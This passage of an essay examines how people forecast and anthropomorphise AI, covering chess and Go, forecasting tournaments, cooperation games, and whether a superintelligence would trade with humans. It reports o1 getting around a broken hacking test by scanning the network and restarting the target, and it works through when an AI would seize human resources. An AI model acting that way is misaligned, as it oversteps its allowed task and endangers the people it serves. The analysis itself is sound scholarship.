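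*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* attributes Deep Blue's victory to brute force. It says the machine had a "dumb" way of evaluating a position but looked at two billion positions a second, which was enough to find moves that a human would call inspired. That speed is too high. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the designers' own description of the machine, gives an average of 126 million positions a second for the longer searches of the 1997 match, and a maximum of 330 million. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports a top speed of 2.5 million positions a second for each chess chip, so even if all 480 chips had run constantly at that speed, the total would have been 1.2 billion.

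Calling Deep Blue "dumb" is more misleading than the claim about its speed. Campbell and colleagues list "a complex evaluation function" among the reasons for its success. The 1997 machine scored positions on more than 8,000 features, including pawn structure. After the 1996 match, the team decided that Deep Blue already searched well enough. They spent most of the next year on how it evaluated positions, adding features to fix specific problems seen in the games against Kasparov.

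So Deep Blue won through both calculation and a crude version, supplied by its designers, of some of the knowledge that Kasparov thought a computer couldn't have. His 1989 remark is still a good example of mechanomorphism, since he ruled out a machine champion because of what machines are. His 1996 forecast was wrong for a more ordinary reason. He understood Deep Blue's weaknesses well enough to beat it, and then expected them to last longer than they did.

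### Lee Sedol and AlphaGo

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui by five games to none. In March 2016 it faced Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. Lee predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1. Many other professionals also expected him to win, because they had studied the games against Fan and found moves that a top professional would punish.

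Lee also thought a program could not yet match human intuition. The day before the match, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, explained how AlphaGo narrows down the moves it considers. Lee then conceded that the program might imitate intuition to some extent, and became less sure of winning 5–0. He lost 4–1. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move so unusual that some commentators took it for a mistake. Lee later said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but this move persuaded him it was creative.

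Lee was probably right that nobody can play Go well by calculation alone. But AlphaGo also had neural networks, trained on human games and then on games against itself, that picked out promising moves and evaluated positions without playing them out. These networks served the same purpose as intuition, and they worked better than Lee had expected.

The professionals who studied the October games may have judged them correctly. DeepMind later gave the October version an Elo rating of 3,144 and the version that played Lee in March a rating of 3,739. With that 595-point lead, the March version would be expected to take about 97% of the points against the October version. Even someone who had judged the October program perfectly would have been badly wrong about March if they had assumed it would improve only a little in five months.

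### Forecasts that were scored

Forecasting tournaments give a fairer picture than famous boasts, because the organisers record every forecast in advance and score them all.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 people to predict global risks and the technologies behind them. They included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores them on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Four of these questions concerned tests of AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

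| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A forecaster who gives events a 10% chance should see one in ten of them happen, so a single surprise proves little. The same advances in language models produced all four results in the table, so they are better treated as one large surprise than as four. The superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of seeing all four only if the results had been independent.

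The superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines for capturing carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, perhaps because they were more hopeful about their own subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so their low AI forecasts probably did not come from a general pessimism about technology.

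A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than either the experts or the superforecasters. Yet individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favored these rules.

Newer results on AI are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, it asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, on METR's time-horizon measure. The figure was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of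 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

The panel's forecast was further off for a test of very hard programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so what looks like five years of progress in a few weeks amounts to a few more problems solved. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

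Some forecasters have done much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its monthly newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
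| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters expected dramatic progress, but they did not always overestimate it. Their predictions were close on mathematics, too high on fixing software and too low on hacking. Their largest errors were on revenue and public opinion.

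### Promises that failed

Most early forecasts of AI were much too optimistic. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth College summer workshop that gave the field its name suggested that ten scientists could make significant progress in two months on getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Two years later the economist Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was thirty years too early.

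Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, think the Dartmouth proposal would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time, since the people who wrote it knew more about the subject than almost anyone. They rate the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the field's claims, much more highly. Dreyfus argued that human experts rely on intuition and on their experience of having a body and living in the world, which programs built from explicit rules lacked. This is close to Kasparov's reasoning, and for several decades it led to better forecasts than the builders' confidence did. Comparing machines with human minds can therefore be useful when it identifies something that current machines need and don't have.

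In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the forecast as missed. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of reading images. Radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and decide which scans a patient needs. If a person can read scans at an expert level, we can usually assume that they can do the rest of the job. Hinton seems to have assumed the same of a program, which would mean that he overrated AI by judging it as if it were human.

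Of the five forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger counts as settled, four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal, came true. These results seem to contradict FRI's because the site collects the most prominent public predictions, which tend to come from people who run AI companies or expect great things of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, likewise found that company leaders were a little too optimistic over an 18-month period, while superforecasters and the public were much too pessimistic. Developments that the leaders expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

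The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their own scenario's figures in early 2026 and found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace they had described, which they raised to about 75% with more data (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). Forecasters who grade themselves deserve some suspicion. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the futurist Ray Kurzweil's old predictions, the predictions held up surprisingly well, but his own assessment of them was very inaccurate. Lifland and Kokotajlo do at least report that their forecast was off, as does Todd, who thinks his own forecasts were too low.

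People can overrate an AI even while they are using it. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had expected savings of nearly 40%.

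The slowdown may not have lasted. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools in late 2025, it estimated that AI saved returning programmers 18% of their time and new recruits 4%, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers now kept tasks out of the trial if they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The more useful result here is that programmers in the first trial were wrong about the direction of the effect, even though they could have timed themselves.

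### Growth, caution and wording

A low forecast can come from exponential-growth bias, the habit of expecting something that multiplies to grow by a fixed amount each year, rather than from a picture of what machines are like. If a quantity goes from 2 to 4 in one year, a forecaster with this bias will expect it to reach 10 after three more years, but if it keeps doubling it will reach 32. Todd admits to a mistake of this kind, saying he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test could be as large a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%.

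*So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 magazine article, reports that the search speed of the chess computers Kasparov faced had increased 4,000-fold since 1985, doubling about once a year from 50,000 positions a second to 200 million. In 1988 the speed was 700,000. Someone who then expected it to keep rising by the same amount each year would have predicted about 2.7 million for 1997, when the actual speed was about 75 times higher. Someone who expected it to keep multiplying at the same rate would have predicted about 1.9 billion, nearly ten times the actual speed. A forecaster can know that growth is exponential without knowing how long a particular rate will last.

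This bias probably does not explain Kasparov's error either. Computers' chess ratings, unlike their speed, had risen by roughly the same number of points each year, so he could have had plenty of warning by extending a straight line through the ratings.

Many respondents to the AI Digest's survey understood that revenue was growing exponentially but chose too low a rate. They expected it to double or triple in a year, and it grew by a factor of about 4.8. They also started from an outdated figure, but tripling the correct one would still have given only $19.2 billion.

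Caution could produce the same result. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether this would continue, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty. Simon's promise and Hinton's remark are also good reasons to discount enthusiasts' claims about AI, and for most of the field's history, doing so would have improved people's forecasts.

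Caution becomes a bias when a forecaster keeps revising in the same direction. Someone who expects next year's evidence to shorten their forecast should shorten it now. In November 2026, several forecasters brought their dates for very advanced AI forward after a report from METR. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that they should have done so months earlier, based on what the AI companies had already said. He approves of the new dates, but nobody can check their accuracy yet.

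Some forecasts look cautious only because the question was strict. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, if it comes before 2100. But FRI's definition of AGI requires a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts were also forecasting when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. An expert could answer 2050 and still expect AI to transform programming and science long before then. FRI once presented a forecast of how panelists would vote as if it were the probability of the event, and corrected its report after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

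The forecasts about mathematics show how much wording matters. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve such a problem *or substantially help to solve one*. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. In November, Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reported that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, another Millennium problem. A confirmed proof by a person and an AI together would clearly count under the panel's wording and might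 be disputed under the survey's, but 2054 looks like a poor forecast under either.

### Would anthropomorphism leave a different pattern?

If forecasters judge AI by what people find hard, their errors should depend on the task. They would underestimate AI on tasks that people find very hard and overestimate it on tasks that people find easy. If they have only misjudged the rate of growth, they should make similar errors about anything that grows quickly, including things that have no mind.

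The results of FRI's 2022 tournament partly fit the idea that people judge what is hard for machines by what is hard for humans. Forecasters were most surprised by the Olympiad gold medal, which very few people could win, and least surprised by the results on questions about long texts, which an educated adult can usually answer. But there are only four results, and the probabilities forecasters gave also depend on how far each score had to rise.

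Respondents to the 2025 survey were almost exactly right about extremely hard mathematics and too low on simple computer tasks, the opposite of what we would expect if they had judged machines by human standards. A jump in the best mathematics score, from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, gave them some help. The hacking forecasts look more like judgments by human standards. In the few dozen written explanations that Epoch AI reviewed, some people stressed how hard the test was instead of extending the trend in scores. Others gave a reason unrelated to ability, that companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

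In that survey, people underestimated company revenue by a larger proportion than anything else. Something other than a tendency to imagine machines as humanlike must have caused that error, and the same cause could explain many of the low forecasts of ability.

A forecast built from an explicit model also seems to have underestimated the pace of progress. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that matches humans, partly by comparison with the human brain, and estimated that developers could afford that much around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* now considers this date about twenty years too late, but such an AI doesn't exist yet, so the size of the error is also a forecast. It finds that the comparison with the brain has held up well, and looks for the error in other parts of the model.

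Anthropomorphism is easier to identify when forecasters explain their reasons. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster reconsiders his 2025 claim that language models couldn't compete with the best humans at predicting social and political events. One of his reasons was that the models lack the sense of how things usually go that people get from experience. He still thinks their judgement is generally worse than ours. But he now believes that forecasters often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. He had assumed that forecasting well required working the way humans do, and Kasparov made much the same mistake about chess.

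How far AI has caught up with the best human forecasters is still in dispute. In July 2026 FRI reported that several models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test, and in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, with other AIs in second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that FRI compares new models with human results from 2024.

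The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts that the forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best humans, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Cowen's guess now looks much closer. But we can't tell from Silver's estimate alone whether he doubted that a machine could have human judgement or was only discounting the hype.

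## What people expect from AI in games, negotiation and debate

In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that people expect a punched AI to punch back, as a human would. He based this on a conversation he said he kept having, not on an experiment. He would explain that an AI has no instinct for some human habit, such as retaliating. The other person would reply that the AI would notice the habit is useful and give itself the instinct.

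He answered that an AI can do something useful without having an instinct for it. Human neurons fire only about 200 times a second, too slowly for someone to reason about whether to return a punch, so humans need a reflex. A fast computer could consider the reasons for hitting back every time, with a delay of perhaps a millisecond, and hold back when they didn't apply. They often wouldn't apply, because a crowd that saw an AI hit a human would want the AI destroyed.

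An AI could get the idea of retaliating from Tit for Tat, a well-known strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Yudkowsky noted that Tit for Tat succeeds only if some of the other players take its behaviour into account.

People who expect an AI to retaliate or return a favour because of its feelings are projecting a human motive onto it, but those who expect it to do so because it would gain something may not be. Most experiments record what people expect an AI to do but leave their reasons unclear.

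### Guessing what a chatbot will guess

In one game that economists use to study strategic thinking, three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so a guess in the low thirties looks good. But a player who expects the others to think of this should guess lower. Repeating this reasoning leads to zero, though few people follow it that far.

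In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students picked numbers in a game with a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. They chose 29 on average against humans and 23 against the language models. Three students chose zero against humans, and 11 did so against the models.

Six of those 11 said that the models could reason their way to zero. Four, to the surprise of Barak and Costa-Gomes, expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would choose zero and share the prize. But the prize was £3 however many people shared it, so the players as a group had nothing to gain from cooperating.

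Both models had in fact chosen 50. ChatGPT justified this with a strategy "known as the 'centipede game'", which is a different game altogether. The students had therefore overrated the models, but the mistake cost them nothing. Against two opponents at 50, a student who guesses g faces a target of

2/3 × (50 + 50 + g)/3 = 2(100 + g)/9

The student wins if the target is closer to their guess, g, than to 50. For a guess below 50, the target must therefore be less than the midpoint, (g + 50)/2. Multiplying both sides by 18 gives 400 + 4g < 450 + 9g, which holds for every guess from 0 to 49. A student who guessed 0 faced a target of 22.2, which is 22.2 from 0 and 27.8 from 50. A student who guessed 49 faced a target of 33.1 and won because 49 is one point closer to it than 50 is. A student who thought the models were brilliant therefore earned the same £3 as one who thought they would guess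 slightly too high.

The difference between 29 and 23 is also less certain than it looks. Every student played against humans before playing against the models, so they may have chosen lower numbers the second time because they had thought about the game for longer. In one session, the game against humans was the first task. Without the 18 students in that session, the difference falls from 6 points to 4.1 and could be due to chance.

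If the gap is real, it doesn't fit the idea that people picture an AI as another human. Most of the students who chose zero expected the models to reason better than other students would. They were wrong about the models of early 2024, but might have been closer about later ones. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes a study in which five models, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, played 16 classic versions of the guessing game. The models chose numbers near zero when the prompt described their opponents as people at a game theory conference, and much higher numbers against first-year undergraduates. They still tended to lose, because they overestimated how logically people would play. They also failed to work out that zero can't lose in a two-player game, where the lower number always wins.

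In another game, people barely changed their strategy as AI opponents were added, even though the best strategy depends entirely on what the opponents do. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran three tournaments in which each player divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and won a state by making more trips there than the opponent. More than 200 people entered. The first tournament had only human players, the second added a few strategies written by language models, and the third had as many AI strategies as human ones. Humans took all of the top ten places in both tournaments that included AI.

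Dagaev and colleagues think entrants reasoned from the rules of the game and paid little attention to who was playing. Entrants may also have had little reason to think harder, since the main prize was a popular science book. Either way, people may have no particular expectation of an AI until someone asks.

### Expecting cooperation and not returning it

Other experiments asked people directly whether they expected an AI to cooperate. The results of *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) contradicted its hypothesis that people cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish.

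In their Trust game, the first player can stop, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. A first player who cares only about points should trust the other if the chance of a fair response is above 43%, because 43% of 70 is about 30.

The researchers used three other games in which both players choose at the same time. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In Chicken, a player does better by defecting only if the other cooperates. In Stag Hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too. The table shows how many people expected their partner to cooperate and how many cooperated themselves.

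| Game | Expected it of a human | Expected it of an AI | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, and none of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. But they were much more willing to take advantage of the AI. Second players in the Trust game already knew that their partner had trusted them, yet only about a third of those facing an AI chose the fair split. In the Stag Hunt game, a player could finish ahead of a cooperative partner only by giving up points, and most people chose not to, which suggests that they weren't simply trying to beat the AI.

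Karpus and colleagues then designed a game in which the partner could cooperate only out of kindness, because cooperating risked points with no chance of gaining more. Of the people shown this kindness by a human, 43% returned it, compared with 22% of those shown it by an AI. Those who exploited the AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a human.

So people expected an AI to treat them about as well as a human would, but felt less obliged to treat it well in return. Their expectation was reasonable, because the researchers had programmed the AI to cooperate exactly as often as people did and had told participants it was being developed to reason similarly to humans. The result therefore doesn't clearly support the claim that people expect human motives from a machine. However, in four more experiments the researchers dropped this description, and participants still didn't expect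 the AI to be less cooperative than a human.

People who expect the same cooperation from humans and machines may also have different reasons for each. Karpus and colleagues point out that people may expect humans to cooperate because of human psychology, and machines to cooperate because someone built them to be reliable and well disposed. For example, a person can trust a cash machine to pay out without thinking it is generous.

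These games also didn't test how people behave when a partner, human or machine, can retaliate, because each pair played only once. Someone who took all 100 points from an AI might have acted differently if the AI could have done the same to them in the next round.

People's readiness to exploit an AI also differs between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. Among second players in the Trust game, 56% of the Japanese chose the fair split with an AI and 66% with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the Americans, 34% chose it with an AI and 75% with a human. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average,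 and Americans who had done so rated theirs at 0.7. Expectations differed much less, with 57% of the Japanese and 63% of the Americans expecting the AI to cooperate across both games.

The Japanese data are from 2021, before most people had talked to a chatbot. The AI in these experiments appeared as a line of text on a screen and picked one of two symbols.

### Talking before playing

Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels had people play the prisoner's dilemma with language models before Barak and Costa-Gomes ran their experiment. But a selfish player in a single round should defect whatever the other player does, so the choice alone doesn't reveal what that player expected. Choices can reveal expectations when the same two players meet repeatedly, because each can then punish the other.

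With the points that Karpus and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 70 each per round and two who defect get 30 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 100 once. If the partner responds by defecting from then on, the cheat gets 30 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if

70/(1 − d) ≥ 100 + 30d/(1 − d)

where d is the chance that there will be another round. This works out as d ≥ 3/7, or about 43%. Selfish players can therefore cooperate without any goodwill, as long as each expects to need the other again and believes that the other would retaliate.

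In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2. They cooperated 49% of the time without communication and 84% of the time when they could chat with the AI before the first round. Chatting again before every round added less than one percentage point. With chat, people cooperated with the AI as much as people do with each other, so the reluctance seen in the earlier American experiments disappeared.

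But people tended to cooperate with GPT-5.2 unconditionally, whereas under the same chat conditions they tend to cooperate with a human only as long as the human does. This worked well because the AI started out cooperative and rarely defected first. Perhaps the chat convinced people that the AI would keep its word, or perhaps they saw no point in punishing a program. An AI that started to cheat could have done very well against such players, at least until they noticed.

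This experiment is the closest of these to a negotiation, because the players could agree on a plan before acting. But they had no terms to bargain over, and the rules fixed what each outcome was worth. In a real negotiation, each side also has to guess how little the other would accept and what the other would do if talks failed. Barak and Costa-Gomes list bargaining games among the settings where researchers still need to study how people deal with language models.

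People who expect present models to cooperate are usually right. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models with people who played either with one fixed partner or with changing partners. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners changed, since they then had less to gain from a good relationship. Most of the models cooperated more than people did in both conditions. Gemma cooperated in 93% of rounds with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones, and Qwen cooperated in every round. Phi was an exception, cooperating only 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones.

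A player that cooperates in every round would also cooperate with someone who cheats, so it isn't reciprocating. People who deal with a model that plays this way may wrongly think it returns favours. They would have to cheat it to find out, and most people who are getting on well with a partner have no reason to try.

### Losing an argument to a machine

Negotiators also try to change each other's minds, and AI has become very good at this in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

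| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. Coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The gain from coaching was small enough to be due to chance.

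In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its checkable factual claims fell from an average of about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The people it persuaded changed their minds after reading many ordinary points very quickly, whereas someone who imagines losing an argument to a machine probably pictures a single point too clever to answer.

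The accuracy of a persuader's claims mattered less than their quantity. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (correlation 0.05). This suggests that people who expect to notice when an AI is bluffing may not.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. All the conversations were written and between strangers, so a trusted friend or a good speaker might do better against an AI than the debaters did.

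The study doesn't show that anyone had underestimated the AI, because its main results include no forecast from the debaters, the canvassers or the public of how the contest would go. The people being persuaded didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and nobody asked them which they thought it was. The debaters knew that their bonus depended on how they compared with the AI. If the researchers had asked the debaters to bet on the result beforehand, we would know whether these experts in persuasion expected to lose.

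### A partner that can do without the deal

People in these experiments generally expected an AI to cooperate about as often as a human would, which is a fair guess for present models or even too low. The results therefore give little evidence that people's expectations of reciprocity are already mistaken. But they show that people easily come to expect reciprocity, even from a program they know only from a short description.

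We can learn much less about a superintelligence from the games, because their rules make each player depend on the other. In the Trust game, the second player can't get more than 30 points unless the first player cooperates. The experimenter hands out the money, and neither player can take it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cheating stops being worthwhile because the partner can cut the cheat's score from 100 to 30. If the partner couldn't do that, the cheat would score 100 in every round, and a selfish player would have no reason to cooperate, however likely another round was.

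Current models also have nothing of their own at stake. A person who chooses the fair split in the Trust game gives up 30 points that would have become real money, but a language model could not have spent that money. Its generosity may show how its developers trained it, but not what it would do if cooperating got in the way of a goal it was actually pursuing.

None of these experiments asked what people would expect from an AI that could achieve its goals without their agreement. If people still expected it to cooperate, they could be wrong, but only if such an AI had no reason to bargain.

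## Whether a superintelligence would have reason to bargain

A person who is worse than their neighbour at everything can still have something to sell. The economist David Ricardo showed this for countries in 1817, and some people take it as a reason to trust powerful AIs. His argument rests on comparative advantage, which means having the lower opportunity cost in producing something, or giving up less of other products to make it.

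In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a person who uses 10,000 joules to make a hamburger and the same amount to make a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI is far more efficient at both, but it gives up four hamburgers for each video it makes, while the person gives up only one.

So the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers per video would benefit both.

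The swap saves the person 10,000 joules and the AI 10. Armstrong objects that the AI could gain far more by taking the person's energy. With the 10,000 joules the person uses to make one video, the AI could make 500. The trade saves it only enough energy for half a video, so the AI would gain a thousand times as much by taking as by trading.

An AI might still hold back if its attempt to take everything could fail. Armstrong imagines a person who makes 100 videos a day and a world that lasts one day. He says the AI would try to take everything even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. Success would give it enough energy for 50,000 videos, so it would gain one video on average. But this calculation leaves out the trade that a failed attempt would presumably end. A day's trade saves the AI enough energy for 50 videos, so it should attack only if its chance of success is better than about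 one in 1,000. It would need better odds still if it had other things to lose. An AI that already had as much energy as the person, and expected humans to destroy it if it failed, would need about an even chance.

Armstrong thinks countries trade peacefully for reasons that might not apply to an AI. Hardly any country is better than another at everything. Most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, so an invader would have to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. Wars also damage the winner, and governments have to persuade their own citizens to fight.

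### Horses and sunlight

In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's arithmetic on comparative advantage but objects that it assumes both sides continue to exist. After cars replaced horses, horses could still pull things, but their work was not always worth the hay they ate, and owners sent them to glue factories.

Armstrong's example shows how this could happen to people. The AI would never trade more than 20 joules for a video, because it can make one with that much energy. A person needs 10,000 joules to make one. Someone who already owns that energy can make a video and sell it, but someone who had to buy the energy first would get back at most 20 joules from each sale. Comparative advantage therefore helps people who already own the resources they need to live, and it gives the AI no reason to let them keep those resources.

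*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* identifies self-ownership as the missing condition. In Ricardo's model, each country trades only if it gains compared with being left alone, a choice horses never had. If England had conquered Portugal, it would still have gained by setting the Portuguese to work at whatever they did comparatively best, but it would not have had to pay them. Trade also doesn't rule out theft. Europeans bought furs from Native Americans and also took their land.

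Yudkowsky was mainly answering a different reassurance, that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy. Bernard Arnault, whose fortune Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, would lose the same share of his wealth by giving away $77, and he still wouldn't give $77 to anyone who asked. A stranger also couldn't count on selling him a biscuit for $77, even if it were worth that much to him, because he can buy one for less elsewhere.

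Yudkowsky acknowledges that rich people do give money away. He claims only that being able to afford a gift is no reason to make it. Sparing humanity could require an even smaller sacrifice, since human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But an AI with no interest in people would still gain something by using that energy itself.

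This assumes an AI that always wants more. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, and argues that companies will keep building such AIs because they are more profitable than easygoing ones. His evidence is a hacking test of OpenAI's model o1. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a fault in the test's setup, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer.

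The episode shows great persistence at a set task, which isn't the same as an unlimited drive to acquire resources. Yudkowsky also points to the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn, but it has no goal once the game is over. He further argues that a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to save itself effort. This is possible, but it is a conjecture about how future AIs will be designed. If a superintelligence could be satisfied with limited resources, the case for leaving Earth alone would be much stronger than the comparison with Arnault suggests.

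### Paying the ants

People who doubt that an AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks they misunderstand why we don't. Ants could do a lot of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, digging tunnels, or chasing other insects off crops.

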